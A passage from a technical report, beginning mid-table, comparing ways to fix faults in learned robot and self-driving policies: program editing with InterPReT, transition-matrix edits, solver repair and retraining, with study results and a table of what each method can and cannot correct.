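| Training track, unusual starts | 8.5 | 0.9 to 16.0 |
| Training track, random errors in the controls | 11.0 | 1.6 to 20.4 |
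| New tracks | 8.1 | 1.8 to 14.4 |

InterPReT did better in the three harder tests, although the intervals are wide. Its users also needed less data, averaging 5,455 "demonstrations" against 9,699. These are probably individual time steps, which would make the averages about 3.6 and 6.5 minutes of driving. The two groups found their systems about equally usable.

InterPReT's users rated their car's driving on the training track higher than the other group did, but the two groups' expectations for new tracks did not clearly differ. Seeing a summary of the program evidently didn't make InterPReT's users more confident that it would drive well there.

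One participant's summary used a variable called "border" to describe sharp corners. The participant then told the car to accelerate if "border" was below 0.4, and the next program contained exactly that test. This is close to editing the code directly, but it doesn't require knowing how to program.

However, InterPReT's language model rewrites the whole program from the full list of instructions each time someone adds one, and training then adjusts all the program's numbers. A request about corners could also change how the car brakes on a straight road. Zhu and colleagues measured how well people could teach a policy from the start, but didn't test how reliably an instruction removes a particular fault.

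### Editing compared with retraining

A developer usually corrects a black-box policy with more data, either by retraining it from scratch or by fine-tuning it, which continues its training on new examples. When the correction is a clearly stated rule, this can take much more data than editing the policy directly. Suppose the demonstrations include 50 red lights and the drivers ran five of them. In a policy based on counts, the developer would have to add 450 correctly handled red lights to reduce the rate from 10% to 1%. Deleting the five bad examples would be quicker if the developer could find them. A neural network doesn't follow the counts as exactly, so the developer would also have to test how much the new data had helped.

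The lunchbox experiment suggests that an edit can work at least as well as retraining. The edited LVIN followed the banana-first rule somewhat more reliably than an LVIN trained from scratch on it. But the comparison measured only how well each network followed the new rule, not side effects.

Fine-tuning can have side effects on any of a network's behaviours, because it changes weights that many of them share. The Toyota Research Institute's cup-turning policy even got worse at the task it was fine-tuned for. An auditor can use a transition matrix to see which behaviours an edit can't have changed, but a fine-tuned network has no equivalent.

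| Method | What a person supplies | Where behaviour can change | What it can't correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix edit | New entries | States from which the edited state is reachable | Movement and perception |
| Solver repair | A few marked mistakes | Wherever the rule uses the changed thresholds | Faulty controllers, missing states |
| InterPReT | Instructions and demonstrations | Anywhere in the program | Faults that need better driving than the demonstrations show |
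| Retraining or fine-tuning | Demonstrations of the right behaviour | Anywhere | Faults for which nobody can supply good examples |

Retraining can address the widest range of faults, including some that a matrix edit can't. If a camera-based policy misses red lights in low sun, a developer can collect examples in low sun and train on them. Retraining can also improve a clumsy movement that nobody could describe as a rule. However, the developer can't be sure in advance that the new data will correct the fault.

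### Faults that have no entry

The strongest argument against relying on edits is that changing a matrix entry might not have prevented any of the ten failures in the 200 robot-arm runs. Nine were mechanical, and no entry controls how firmly the hand grips a banana. The tenth was a bad path, which may have come from the part of LVIN that models movement.

Perception faults, such as a camera missing a red light, have no entry in the transition matrix either. Araki and colleagues gave the planner the location of every proposition, so their trials can't show how common such faults are.

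Changing the rule can sometimes lessen the effect of a mechanical fault. If the robot dropped the banana on the way to the lunchbox, the state machine could go back from S3 to S2 and try again. The banana slipped in 5% of the 2019 runs, so one retry would reduce failures from slipping to about 0.25% if the attempts were independent and the robot could still reach the banana. LVIN can't learn to do this from its matrix alone, because it ties each proposition to a place and a banana can slip anywhere. Separate software would have to detect the drop and reset the state.

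The trials probably underestimate how often a rule is at fault, because the learned rule they started with was already correct for the task. A policy learned from careless drivers could have many faults that an edit would fix. An auditor should therefore sort the failures by cause before recommending a repair, and test the gripper and the camera separately from the matrix.
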